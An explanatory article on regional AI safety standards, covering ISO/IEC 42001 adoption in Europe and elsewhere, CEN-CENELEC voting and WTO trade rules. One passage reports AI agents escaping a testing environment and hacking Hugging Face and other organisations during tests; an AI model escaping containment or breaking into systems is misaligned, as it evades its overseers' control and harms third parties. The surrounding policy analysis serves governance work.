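# Regional AI Safety Standards: How They Build on International Frameworks and When They Bind

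## International frameworks, regional layers and the meaning of "binding"

Regional AI safety standards are the specifications, guides, codes and treaties that a group of countries in one region adopts to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer. Most regions start from an international framework, meaning a standard or set of principles that a worldwide body or a broad group of states has agreed, and add a regional layer. In Europe that layer includes technical standards that support the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter requirements for riskier AI systems. In Southeast Asia, the governments of ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) published a voluntary guide in 2024. The African Union, an organisation of 55 states, adopted a continental AI strategy the same year.

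These texts vary widely in force, and their titles do not reliably show how much they have. A standard described as voluntary may in practice determine how a product reaches the European market, while a treaty may require nothing new of companies until a parliament acts.

### Standards, laws, guidelines and principles

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish many of the world's technical standards. Their *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019) defines a standard narrowly, as a document that is based on consensus, has been approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus means that no important part of the interests concerned sustains its opposition on a substantive point, and it does not require unanimity.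 A committee can therefore proceed when one firm keeps objecting, but it will struggle to publish a standard that a whole industry opposes.

A law comes from a legislature, or from an executive with the power to regulate, and public authorities enforce it. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires companies to follow them. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade makes the same distinction, treating "technical regulations" as mandatory government measures and standards as voluntary, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency.

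Guidelines and principles are looser than standards. The principle that people should stay in control of an AI system, for example, includes no steps for achieving it. A guideline might suggest that a company name someone who can switch the system off. A standard could make this a requirement, with a written record for an auditor to inspect, and a law could fine a company that sells the system without meeting that requirement. However, ISO and IEC publish pure guidance under the same kind of number as documents full of requirements, so a buyer has to read a document to see whether it contains anything an auditor could check.

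There is disagreement over how many substantive decisions are made in standards rather than in law. In *Position*, an argument for common technical protocols in AI governance, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) say that laws define acceptable behaviour for an AI system and standards specify how a company demonstrates it. That division is hard to keep in practice. Wasi and colleagues accept that no definition of fairness is correct for every case, so a committee that picks the metric for a bias test also settles part of what "fair" will mean under the law.

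### Who acts at each level

A joint committee of ISO and IEC, SC 42, has carried out the international technical work on AI since 2017. National standards bodies supply its officers. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), lists working-group heads from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Political organisations take part without a vote, and ISO lists the OECD, UNESCO, the European Commission and the World Trade Organization among the committee's liaisons.

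ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), one of the committee's three most relevant documents, contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to set and pursue its objectives for AI. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the text without deviations. The standard requires top management to adopt an AI policy, and the organisation to assess and treat its AI risks, assess the impact of its systems, run internal audits and correct what goes wrong. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can apply it and can seek certification, a written statement from an independent body that they meet the requirements.

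The standard sets no required level of accuracy or safety for products and avoids specific guidance on management processes, so two certified companies may manage risk quite differently. It also defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", an effect that may be positive or negative. A lost business opportunity therefore counts as a risk just as an injury to a customer does. In the EU's AI Act, risk concerns only harm, and this mismatch is one of the reasons Europe did not simply adopt the international text.

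The companion document ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management to organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. Any organisation can customise the guidance to its own context, according to the IEC's catalogue entry (ISO/IEC, 2023). Because of that flexibility, a company cannot fail to meet the standard, so a certificate for it would not be useful. ISO/IEC 22989 supplies concepts and terms. NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI*, an overview from a Norwegian research centre, describes it as material for the writers of other standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 takes its vocabulary from it. In 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make ISO/IEC 22989 available free of charge, which is sensible because people working with the other standards need its definitions.

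Governments have their own international frameworks. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for AI that is transparent, robust, accountable and respectful of human rights. Governments that adhere to them make a political commitment but take on no legal duty. The Group of Seven (G7) published its voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023 for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Its eleven actions include testing systems before and after release and sharing information about incidents.

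Regional standards bodies write or adopt technical standards, while regional political bodies agree strategies, guides and sometimes treaties. The standards bodies include CEN and CENELEC in Europe, the African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO) and the GCC Standardization Organization (GSO) in the Gulf. Their members are national standards bodies or the governments behind them. ASEAN and the African Union are political bodies, which act through ministers and heads of government. An ASEAN guide on AI is therefore not a standard, even if it contains technical advice. The distinction is less clear in the Gulf, where GSO prepares mandatory technical regulations as well as voluntary standards. The European Union is unusual among political bodies because its laws can bind companies directly.

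National bodies send the experts and cast the votes at ISO and IEC, then publish the resulting standards at home, sometimes by way of a regional body. A standard's code often shows this route. BSI's *Information technology* (2024), the British edition of the risk guidance, has the reference BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024. "ISO/IEC" marks the international text, "EN" its adoption as a European standard and "BS" its publication in Britain. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, also has the "EN" prefix.

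A supplier, such as a company that sells software for sorting job applications, hires a certifier to audit its management system against ISO/IEC 42001. If the audit goes well, the certifier issues a certificate, returns for surveillance audits, and can later suspend or withdraw the certificate. An accreditor, in most countries a single national body, checks that the certifier is competent. Customers therefore don't have to take the supplier's word, but they do have to trust the certifier and the accreditor. Since 2025 a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set the rules for certifiers of AI management systems. According to the summary by iTeh Standards (2025), an online seller of standards, these rules cover audit time, the choice of the audit team and the withdrawal of certificates. The seller's page for the Slovenian edition pairs the certifier BSI with the British accreditor UKAS, and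 Bureau Veritas with the French accreditor COFRAC.

### Why regions add a layer

An international framework has to be acceptable to Washington, Beijing and Brussels, so it tends to leave out matters on which their laws and values differ. The EU's AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and was meant to set requirements for the AI systems that reach the public, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisations that provide or use those systems. A region with a law like the AI Act needs a more specific standard and may prefer to write its own.

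Language and data give a more practical reason for regional standards. A safety test in English gives weak evidence about how a chatbot will answer in Amharic, Lao or Gulf Arabic, and a medical system trained mostly on data from European hospitals may do worse on patients elsewhere. International committees can require companies to consider these differences in general terms, but someone with local knowledge still has to write the test questions.

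Regional blocs also exist in large part to build markets. If each member state wrote its own AI rules, a start-up would face a new set at every border, and common European or African standards are meant to prevent this. But regional standards can also create barriers with the rest of the world. Wasi and colleagues warn that divergent regimes already act as a trade barrier that weighs most on small and medium-sized firms. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a Montreal report with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off for rule-makers: a distinct rule may improve on existing ones but further complicates the landscape, while a copied rule simplifies the landscape but entrenches whatever it copies. They point to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, which suggests that the landscape is already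 complicated.

Another reason to work regionally is limited national capacity. Evaluating an advanced model takes specialist staff, computing power and access that only the developer can grant. Many states have none of these, but neighbours that pool their experts can at least read the developer's evidence critically. Unlike the other reasons, this one calls for laboratories and people more than for another document, and a regional guide adds little without them.

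### Three questions inside the word "binding"

Whether a regional layer is binding is hard to answer with a yes or no because the question combines at least three others: whom the text binds, what it obliges them to do, and what happens if they don't comply.

A treaty binds states, and it normally affects companies only once a national parliament or regulator has turned it into domestic rules. A state can comply with a loosely worded treaty through laws it already has. Under general international law, only a state injured by a breach has standing to complain about it. This suits AI rules poorly, because the people a government fails to protect are often its own.

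Some rules bind only standards bodies. Under the rules of CEN and CENELEC, their national members must publish each European standard as a national standard and withdraw national standards that conflict with it. Companies in those countries can still ignore the standard without breaking any rule.

A company may have duties from several sources at once. The AI Act binds it legally, with fines that Wasi and colleagues put at up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. A contract may require it to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and if the certificate lapses, it can lose the customer or face a claim for damages. If it adopted the standard purely by choice, the worst direct consequence of a failed audit is losing the certificate. If it fails to follow a voluntary guide, usually only journalists and rivals are there to notice.

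### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposes that rules in world politics vary along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states or other actors, so that legal procedures and remedies apply to their conduct. Precision is the degree to which the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each dimension can vary independently of the others.

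Two cases from Abbott and colleagues show that a rule can rate high on one dimension and low on another. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer is a treaty that legally binds its parties, so they rate it high on obligation. They rate it low on precision and delegation because most of its commitments are worded generally, sometimes only as encouragement, and no independent authority backs them. They rate technical standards low on obligation and delegation but high on precision. A standard for a screw thread, for example, sets exact requirements that engineers are free to ignore.

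AI standards fit the second case less well than screw threads do. ISO/IEC 42001 is fairly precise about what an organisation must have in place, such as a policy, a risk assessment and an audit programme, but vague about how safe the resulting system must be. It also allows some delegation, because a company that seeks certification lets an outside auditor judge whether it has met the standard. The auditor's power covers only the certificate, though, and is much weaker than a court's.

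Low precision does the most damage when delegation is also low. A ban on reckless driving works tolerably well because judges decide case by case what is reckless, and their decisions add up to something like a rule. Much of international life has no such judge, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors a vague norm is supposed to govern are mostly the ones who interpret it. If an AI guide recommends "appropriate" testing and no body decides what is appropriate, developers decide for themselves whether their testing meets the recommendation.

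The scale describes the form of a rule and does not measure how strict the rule is or how many people obey it. A vague instruction to drive slowly can slow drivers more than an exact limit of 55 miles per hour if they would have kept to 50 anyway. Firms often follow a coordination standard with no legal force because they expect everyone else to follow it. Weak texts can also be strengthened later, as when the vague ozone convention was followed within two years by a precise agreement, the Montreal Protocol. The scale also rates only one text at a time. When a binding law refers to a voluntary standard, as European law does, the two have to be read together, because the law creates the obligation and the standard provides most of the precision.

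### The gap at the frontier

The certification system for management systems is now largely complete, with a standard, rules for certifiers and accredited firms that sell audits. Nothing as settled exists for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The G7 code covers their developers only in general terms, and no international standard specifies which dangerous abilities a developer must test for or what result should stop a release. Part of the difficulty is technical, because an organisation's processes are fairly stable, whereas a model, as Wasi and colleagues point out, may respond differently to prompts that nobody tried at the time of certification.

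Events in the summer of 2026 made the gap harder to ignore. OpenAI said in July that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked the software repository Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint declaration. Its first 22 signatories included the President of the European Commission and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

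The declaration calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The second request gives regional organisations an explicit role and addresses the shortages of standards and testing capacity together.

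The declaration scores low on all three parts of the scale. It creates no legal duty, and according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it specifies no thresholds and sets up neither an agency nor a global testing regime. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, were not among the first signatories. Both had signed an earlier and much broader statement from a summit in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other countries, but that statement also contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The September declaration is more specific than the New Delhi statement about what an international body would have to do, but far fewer governments support it.

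## Turning an international standard into a regional or national one

If an international body ever writes the common standards called for in the September declaration, they will probably reach most countries through adoption, as AI standards do now. A regional or national standards body adopts an international standard when it publishes its own document based on that standard, or gives the international text the same status as one of its own, and identifies any changes. This definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), known as Guide 21. The guide is still in use; ISO and IEC confirmed it in October 2023, according to Genorma's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC Guide 21-1:2005* (2005).

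If a regional or national body adopts an international standard without changes, a company that meets the international standard also meets the adopted version. If the body makes changes, the company has to find out what they are and may need a second audit.

### Identical, modified and not equivalent

Guide 21 sorts regional and national standards into three degrees of correspondence with the international original. An identical standard has the same technical content and structure, with the same wording or an exact translation. Its publisher may correct misprints, change a decimal comma to a point, replace "lifts" with "elevators" or add advice that alters no requirement. Under the "vice versa principle", anything acceptable under the international standard is also acceptable under the identical one, and the reverse. The Indian and European editions of ISO/IEC 42001 are both identical to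 the original.

A modified standard contains technical changes. It may drop, add or alter requirements, or offer alternatives to them. The publisher has to mark and explain each change, and keep enough of the original structure for readers to compare the two texts. Suppose a Gulf edition of ISO/IEC 42001 added a compulsory test of every chatbot in Arabic. A company that met the Gulf edition would also meet the international standard, but the reverse might not be true.

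Under Guide 21, a standard is not equivalent, and does not count as an adoption, if the publisher has changed the content and structure without clearly identifying the changes, or if only a minority of the international provisions remain. A committee that copied the impact assessment from ISO/IEC 42001 and wrote the rest itself would produce a non-equivalent standard. Europe's draft quality-management standard for AI, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is also a new text, although it has an annex on how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001.

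A standard's reference number often shows how closely it matches the international one. Only an identical standard may keep the international number, as EN ISO/IEC 23894 does, and a modified one gets a purely regional or national number. European electrical standards follow a variant of this rule. KAN's *European amendments to IEC standards*, from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, explains that an unchanged IEC standard becomes "EN IEC" plus its number, while a changed one keeps the digits but loses "IEC". Publishers can also print IDT (identical), MOD (modified) or NEQ (not equivalent) after the title.

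Guide 21 accepts that full adoption may be impractical for reasons such as national security, health, safety, the environment, climate or geography. Fundamental rights, which the EU's AI Act protects, are not among its examples, though the list is open-ended. The guide argues for marking changes because visible deviations tend to be questioned and removed, while hidden ones can outlast the reasons for them. Small changes also add up. If two countries each make edits they consider trivial, products that meet one country's standard may no longer be accepted under the other's.

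### From proposal to publication

The European procedure is the most developed regional one, and CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) describes it in detail. A national standards body, a technical committee, the European Commission or a trade association can propose a project. The Technical Board, which has one delegate from each member, decides whether to accept it, and at least five members must commit to taking part.

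Before drafting a new text, the committee must establish whether published international work exists and would be acceptable as a European Standard. For AI, that committee is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, its tasks include considering the adoption of standards from SC 42, the international AI committee, and producing standards that primarily support EU legislation, policies, principles and values. Whether a standard is acceptable is therefore partly a legal judgement, because a technically sound text may still be of little use to a committee that needs to support the AI Act.

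The people making this judgement often know the international text well. In Luxembourg, for instance, a single national committee with 28 delegates follows both JTC 21 and SC 42, according to the country's standards body, ILNAS. This is efficient for a small country, but it means some of the same people may argue for a text internationally and later have to decide whether it suits Europe.

Once the committee agrees on a draft, CEN or CENELEC opens a 12-week enquiry, which can run four weeks longer if a member asks in advance. Members collect public comments and vote on the draft, and the committee must decide how to handle each comment. If the vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes, the draft can go straight to publication. Otherwise, the committee prepares a final text for an eight-week formal vote, in which members can only accept or reject the text and must give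 reasons for rejecting it. A committee may hold at most two enquiries. If the second shows no consensus, the committee must drop the project or consider publishing a weaker kind of document.

After a positive vote, the Technical Board notes the approval and sets the dates by which members must announce the standard, publish it nationally and withdraw conflicting national standards. CEN and CENELEC issue the text in English, French and German. A member that wants it in another language makes its own translation and is responsible for its accuracy.

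### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

The European bodies can start this procedure before an international standard is published. CEN and ISO have had a cooperation agreement, the Vienna Agreement, since 1991. It provides for exchanging information, sending representatives to each other's meetings, and approving a standard in parallel at both levels. According to KAN's *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*, committees can choose how closely to cooperate, if at all.

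CENELEC and IEC, which deal with electrical standards, have closer ties. Their current agreement, the Frankfurt Agreement (CENELEC, 2016), replaced versions signed in Lugano and Dresden. CENELEC offers new work to IEC first unless the proposal is incompatible with European needs, and can take the work back if IEC falls behind schedule. With some exceptions, IEC's draft standards automatically go to a vote in CENELEC over the same dates as IEC's own vote. CENELEC also offers the standards it develops itself to IEC for possible conversion into international ones. According to CEN-CENELEC's joint page, 80% of CENELEC's standards are identical to IEC publications or based on them.

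The two votes can still have different results. If IEC's members approve a text and CENELEC's reject it, IEC publishes the standard, and CENELEC decides what to do next. It may draft "common modifications", which change the text for all of Europe. These can include deletions, according to CENELEC's *Common modifications to IEC (draft) standards*. If IEC's members reject a text that CENELEC's approve, CENELEC can publish it as a European Standard on its own.

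A national committee could vote for a text in IEC and against the same text in CENELEC without contradicting itself. An IEC standard is only a recommendation to its members, whereas CENELEC's members have to implement a European Standard, and a committee might recommend a text that it would not want to be required to implement.

Because JTC 21 belongs to both CEN and CENELEC, each of its projects has a lead organisation, whose voting rules normally apply.

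### The weighted vote

In CEN, a European Standard needs at least 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes, with weights ranging from 29 for the largest countries to 3 for Malta and Iceland. Neither organisation counts abstentions.

If a proposal fails, a second count includes only members from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). For example, if Germany, France and the United Kingdom voted against a CEN standard and the other 31 members voted for it, the supporters would represent 64.8% of the total population on the figures in the 2026 rules, just short of the threshold. The second count would leave out the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. The standard would then pass, with 27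 of 29 members in favour, representing 66.7% of the population.

Germany and France would then have to implement a standard that they had opposed. The United Kingdom would not, because a standard that passes only the second count binds members from outside the area only if they voted for it. If the standard had passed the first count, all 34 members would have had to implement it.

For standards that the European Commission has requested, including those for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC count votes from the start both among all members and among only those in the European Economic Area (EEA). A proposal that passes only among the EEA members is adopted. If it passes only among the full membership, the Technical Board looks for consensus, and if there is none, the EEA members make the final decision. British and Turkish experts can help shape a standard for the AI Act, but their countries'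 votes can't get it adopted if the EEA members oppose it.

### A duty on standards bodies

Members must publish each European Standard nationally and withdraw conflicting standards, and they have little discretion in how they do so. They can publish an identical text or endorse the standard in a short notice, normally within six months of the text becoming available. They can't add restrictions or choose among the options in the text, since the standard's users make those choices.

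A related "standstill" rule applies much earlier, from the day a project begins. It forbids members to publish a new or revised national standard on the same subject that is not completely in line with the European one. Even an extra requirement counts as a breach. The German standards body, for example, would need the Technical Board's permission to publish its own, stricter AI management standard while a European one was under way.

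National law can conflict with part of a standard. If the national standards body cannot change that law, it can ask for a deviation, which CEN or CENELEC records in the standard for that country. The body must cite the exact legal requirement and still do everything in its power to bring about the changes that would remove the conflict.

None of this binds companies. CEN and CENELEC's members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees, which accept the duty by joining, within the limits of their legal powers. EU law reinforces the standstill for standards that the Commission has requested, but this too is a commitment by standards bodies. When CEN adopts a standard, a Slovenian software firm may lose the option of following a conflicting Slovenian standard on the same subject.

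The duty to implement CEN and CENELEC standards doesn't depend on EU membership. BSI, the British standards body, still has this duty after the United Kingdom left the EU because it remains a member of both organisations.

Members have weaker duties toward documents that rank below a European Standard. A technical specification must not conflict with a European Standard, but members can keep national standards that conflict with the specification. They do not have to make a technical report available at all. Europe has adopted some international AI texts only in these forms, including a technical report on bias, which appears in AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023).

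### How ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Members of CEN could adopt it without waiting for a European version, because the standstill rule allows a national body to publish an unchanged ISO or IEC standard as long as no European one exists. BSI published it as BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023.

The European adoption took longer. DIN, the German standards body, began its adoption project on 10 February 2025. CEN sent the draft, which was simply the ISO/IEC text, to enquiry on 20 November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. DIN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) gives 12 February 2026, 12 weeks later, as the end of the German enquiry. The Lithuanian standards body closed its consultation in January, and its project page, LSD's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), shows no comments.

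Any technical change would have turned an identical adoption into a modified one, so the enquiry was in effect a choice between accepting and rejecting a text that had been on sale for two years. CEN approved the standard on 13 March 2026, only four weeks after the German enquiry closed. That left no time for an eight-week formal vote, so the committee must have gone straight from enquiry to publication.

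The national editions followed over the next few months. The online seller Standards.ie dates the European text 18 March (*EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026), the Dutch edition March (*NEN-EN-ISO/IEC 42001:2026 en*, 2026) and the Irish edition 2 April (*I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026). It also lists an identical Swedish edition, SS-EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, without a date. The British edition came out on 25 March, according to the reseller technickenormy.cz (*BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026). Slovenia published its edition on 7 May. The German-language edition is dated August in the catalogue of DIN (2026), a month before the September 2026 deadline for publishing the standard and withdrawing conflicting ones.

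The requirements did not change during adoption. The Slovenian edition reproduces CEN's notice that it approved the text "without any modification", and the European part consists of front matter, such as a foreword with the deadlines and the list of countries concerned. On its sales page, *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), BSI says that the new edition has no technical differences from its 2023 edition, and it invites customers who bought the new one in error to ask about a refund. The editions do differ in price. The Irish one costs €82 before tax, and the Czech reseller charges about €383 for the British one.

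Because the vice versa principle applies, a company that meets the 2023 international text also meets the 2026 European one. A certificate issued against the 2023 text should not need a new audit merely because CEN has adopted that text. Adoption also does not give the standard any special standing under the AI Act. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), lists "None" for the directives or regulations linked to its edition. According to the Irish listing, only standards cited in the EU's Official Journal give a presumption of conformity, the legal rule that whoever meets the standard is taken to meet the law.

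Europe's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 gave 34 countries one management standard for AI, and it stops their standards bodies from publishing standards that conflict with it. It also handed control of later changes to ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC normally review their standards at least every five years, but they leave the review of an adopted ISO or IEC standard to ISO or IEC. If Europe came to dislike a clause, it would have to persuade SC 42 to change it, or replace the identical text with a modified version and lose the benefits of a common standard.

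ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, is now going through the same adoption process. The German enquiry on the draft European edition ran until 24 September 2026 (DIN, 2026).

### Adoption outside Europe

ISO members are free to adopt its standards or not, as KAN points out, and most of the world adopts them on those terms. No regional body like CEN can outvote the standards bodies of China, Singapore and India and oblige them to publish a text. Each can adopt an AI standard unchanged, modify it or write its own. India published its edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024, about two years before Europe did. A national body acting alone has only its own interests to reconcile, but its neighbours gain nothing from its decision unless they make the same one, and it can later replace the text without asking them. A foreign buyer comparing national editions therefore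 learns more from the letters IDT (identical) or MOD (modified) on the cover than from the title.

Other regional bodies also lack Europe's close link with the international committees. *The Vienna Agreement*, a Q&A from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), mentions ISO agreements with the Arab and Pan-American standards organisations but says they are generally limited to exchanging information. Without parallel voting, a region normally has to wait for the finished international text before deciding whether to adopt it.

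The Gulf's GSO uses the same terms as Europe. It adopted Guide 21 as a Gulf document (GSO, 2017), so a Gulf edition of an AI standard should state whether it is identical to the international text or modified. In Africa, technical committees of ARSO's member states draft a standard, circulate it to the members for a vote and publish it as an African Standard, with the prefix ARS. It is unclear which AI standards, if any, GSO and ARSO have adopted in these ways.

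The European duty to publish and withdraw comes from CEN and CENELEC's own rules, so it does not bind members of ARSO or GSO. How far an African or Gulf standard replaces national ones depends on ARSO's or GSO's rules and whether members act on them, although in the East African Community a treaty places a similar duty on the states themselves. A manufacturer that finds an African Standard for its product should still check which standard each country has put into force.

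## What world trade rules require of regional standards

ISO members do not have to adopt its standards, but trade law gives most governments a reason to follow them. All 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which limits how far their product rules can depart from international standards. The European Union and its member states are all WTO members. ASEAN and the African Union are not members themselves, so a complaint about one of their texts would have to name the countries that applied it.

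### Mandatory regulations and voluntary standards

The agreement sets different duties for mandatory technical regulations and voluntary standards, although both specify characteristics of products or production processes.

Technical regulations carry the heavier duties. Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, "as a basis for" their regulations, even when a standard is only nearing completion. Governments can depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Article 2.2 forbids regulations that restrict trade more than their aim requires.

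Under Article 2.5, WTO judges presume that a regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it is in accordance with international standards and pursues one of the aims listed in the agreement. The complaining country has to prove otherwise. If a draft regulation departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade, the government must notify the other members while it can still change the text.

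Voluntary standards come under a code of good practice in Annex 3. The code, reproduced in *Key ICT Policy Principles* by the US technology trade group USITO, is open to any standards body in a member's territory and to regional bodies, governmental or not. It repeats the duty to use international standards as a basis but also allows bodies to depart from them when they would give insufficient protection. It requires at least 60 days for comments on a draft, which CEN and CENELEC's 12-week enquiry exceeds.

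Governments must ensure that their own central standards bodies comply with the code. For regional bodies such as CEN or ARSO, they need only take the reasonable measures available to them. This duty is still enforceable in principle. If a regional body breaks the code and this significantly affects another WTO member's trade, that member can bring a dispute, and the judges assess the result as if the body were a member.

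The EU's AI Act counts as mandatory because the agreement's rules for central governments also apply to the EU. The European standards that support the Act are voluntary, at least in form. But in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, WTO judges treated a US "dolphin-safe" label as a technical regulation, although companies could sell tuna without it, because US law controlled every use of the claim. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements* (Lachmann, 2025), a study of digital disputes in WTO committees, reports that the United States made a related argument that a draft Chinese standard on vehicle cybersecurity would become a requirement in practice. It remains open whether a European standard that brings legal advantages under the AI Act would also count as mandatory.

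### How closely a regulation must follow a standard

In 2002, the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the WTO's dispute panels, interpreted Article 2.4 in *EC–Sardines*. According to teaching notes from the Jean Monnet Program (2006), this was its first ruling on the agreement's substantive duties.

A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. Peru sold a related Pacific species. A 1978 standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food standards body, allowed sellers to call such fish "X sardines" if the name did not mislead consumers. The law and custom of the country of sale determined what X could be. *The EC's Labelling of Sardines* (Matsushita, 2003), a Japanese commentary, sets out these facts.

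The Appellate Body held that a regulation is based on a standard only if the two have a very close relationship and, at a minimum, don't contradict each other. The European regulation failed this test because it banned a name that the standard allowed. The Appellate Body also applied Article 2.4 to the regulation even though it was older than the WTO, so a rule's age alone doesn't exempt it.

The panel had required Europe to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the Appellate Body reversed this and put the burden of proof on the complainant. Peru therefore had to show that the Codex standard could achieve Europe's aims, including protecting consumers from confusion. It succeeded, because the evidence did not establish that most European consumers linked the word "sardines" only with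 the European species. Europe changed its rule the next year.

For AI, this leaves room to add requirements. If a Gulf state made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory and added an Arabic test for chatbots, it would probably still be using the international standard as a basis, because the test would not contradict the standard. The rule might lose the presumption under Article 2.5, however, since "in accordance with" seems to require a closer match than "as a basis for". Copying the standard unchanged is legally safest but gives a region the least say over its own rules.

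### Which bodies count as international

Article 2.4 applies only to international standards, and the agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A regional body is open to only some. *US–Tuna II*, the 2012 dispute over the dolphin-safe label, turned partly on this definition. Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition of "dolphin-safe" in an agreement on dolphin conservation, which Crowley and Howse, in *Tuna–Dolphin II*, describe as a regional intergovernmental regime. New countries could join only if the existing parties invited them, so the Appellate Body ruled that the regime was not an international standards body and that the United States had no duty to use its definition. (Mexico won on a separate claim of discrimination.)

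Under the ruling, many kinds of organisation can write standards. According to *Tuna* (2012), a legal commentary published shortly afterwards, a body can qualify even if it has issued only one standard and mainly does other work. On that reading, ASEAN could conceivably count as a standards body in trade law when it publishes a guide on AI. It would still be a regional body, and other countries would not have to use its guide.

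The judges also relied on six principles for developing international standards, which the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade adopted in 2000. The text appears in a compilation of committee decisions by the WTO (2017):

- Transparency: bodies announce new work early, publish their programmes and leave time for written comments.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage, from the proposal to the vote.
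- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no supplier, country or region, and it tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards respond to regulatory and market needs, do not distort competition and, where possible, specify performance instead of design.
- Coherence: bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
- Development dimension: bodies look for practical ways to help developing countries take part, so that the process does not exclude them in effect.

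It is not quite settled whether an international standard must be adopted by consensus. In *EC–Sardines*, the Appellate Body held that a text can be a standard without it. Ten years later, it treated the six principles, which include consensus, as an agreement among WTO members on how to interpret the treaty.

ISO and IEC are the obvious candidates for AI. Their joint committee JTC 1's page *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* presents these procedural rules as a way to safeguard the six principles. The principles also apply when an international body delegates drafting to a regional one, as ISO can do with CEN under the Vienna Agreement. The OECD and the G7 decide whom to admit, so the OECD's AI Principles and the G7's Hiroshima code would probably fail the openness test despite their influence.

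Governments disagree about whether organisations in between count as international standards bodies. EU law lists ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as the international bodies, but Weiss (2016), in an article for the US-based standards developer ASTM, reads the committee's decision as depending on a body's process rather than its name. That reading benefits ASTM, though the text of the decision supports it fairly well. The disagreement affects AI because other US-based organisations, such as the engineers' association IEEE, write AI standards and would like regulators abroad to use them.

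### Whether AI systems are products

The TBT Agreement excludes services. A surgical robot that contains AI is clearly a product, but a chatbot that people reach through a browser looks more like a service. If it is one, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies instead, and it has no comparable general duty to base regulations on international standards. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* examines the EU's AI Act under both treaties. Ko (2026), a South Korean trade official, points out in *Legal Challenges the EU AI Act Raises for Implementing the WTO TBT Agreement* that the TBT Agreement's drafters had tangible goods with fixed properties in mind, whereas an AI system can keep changing.

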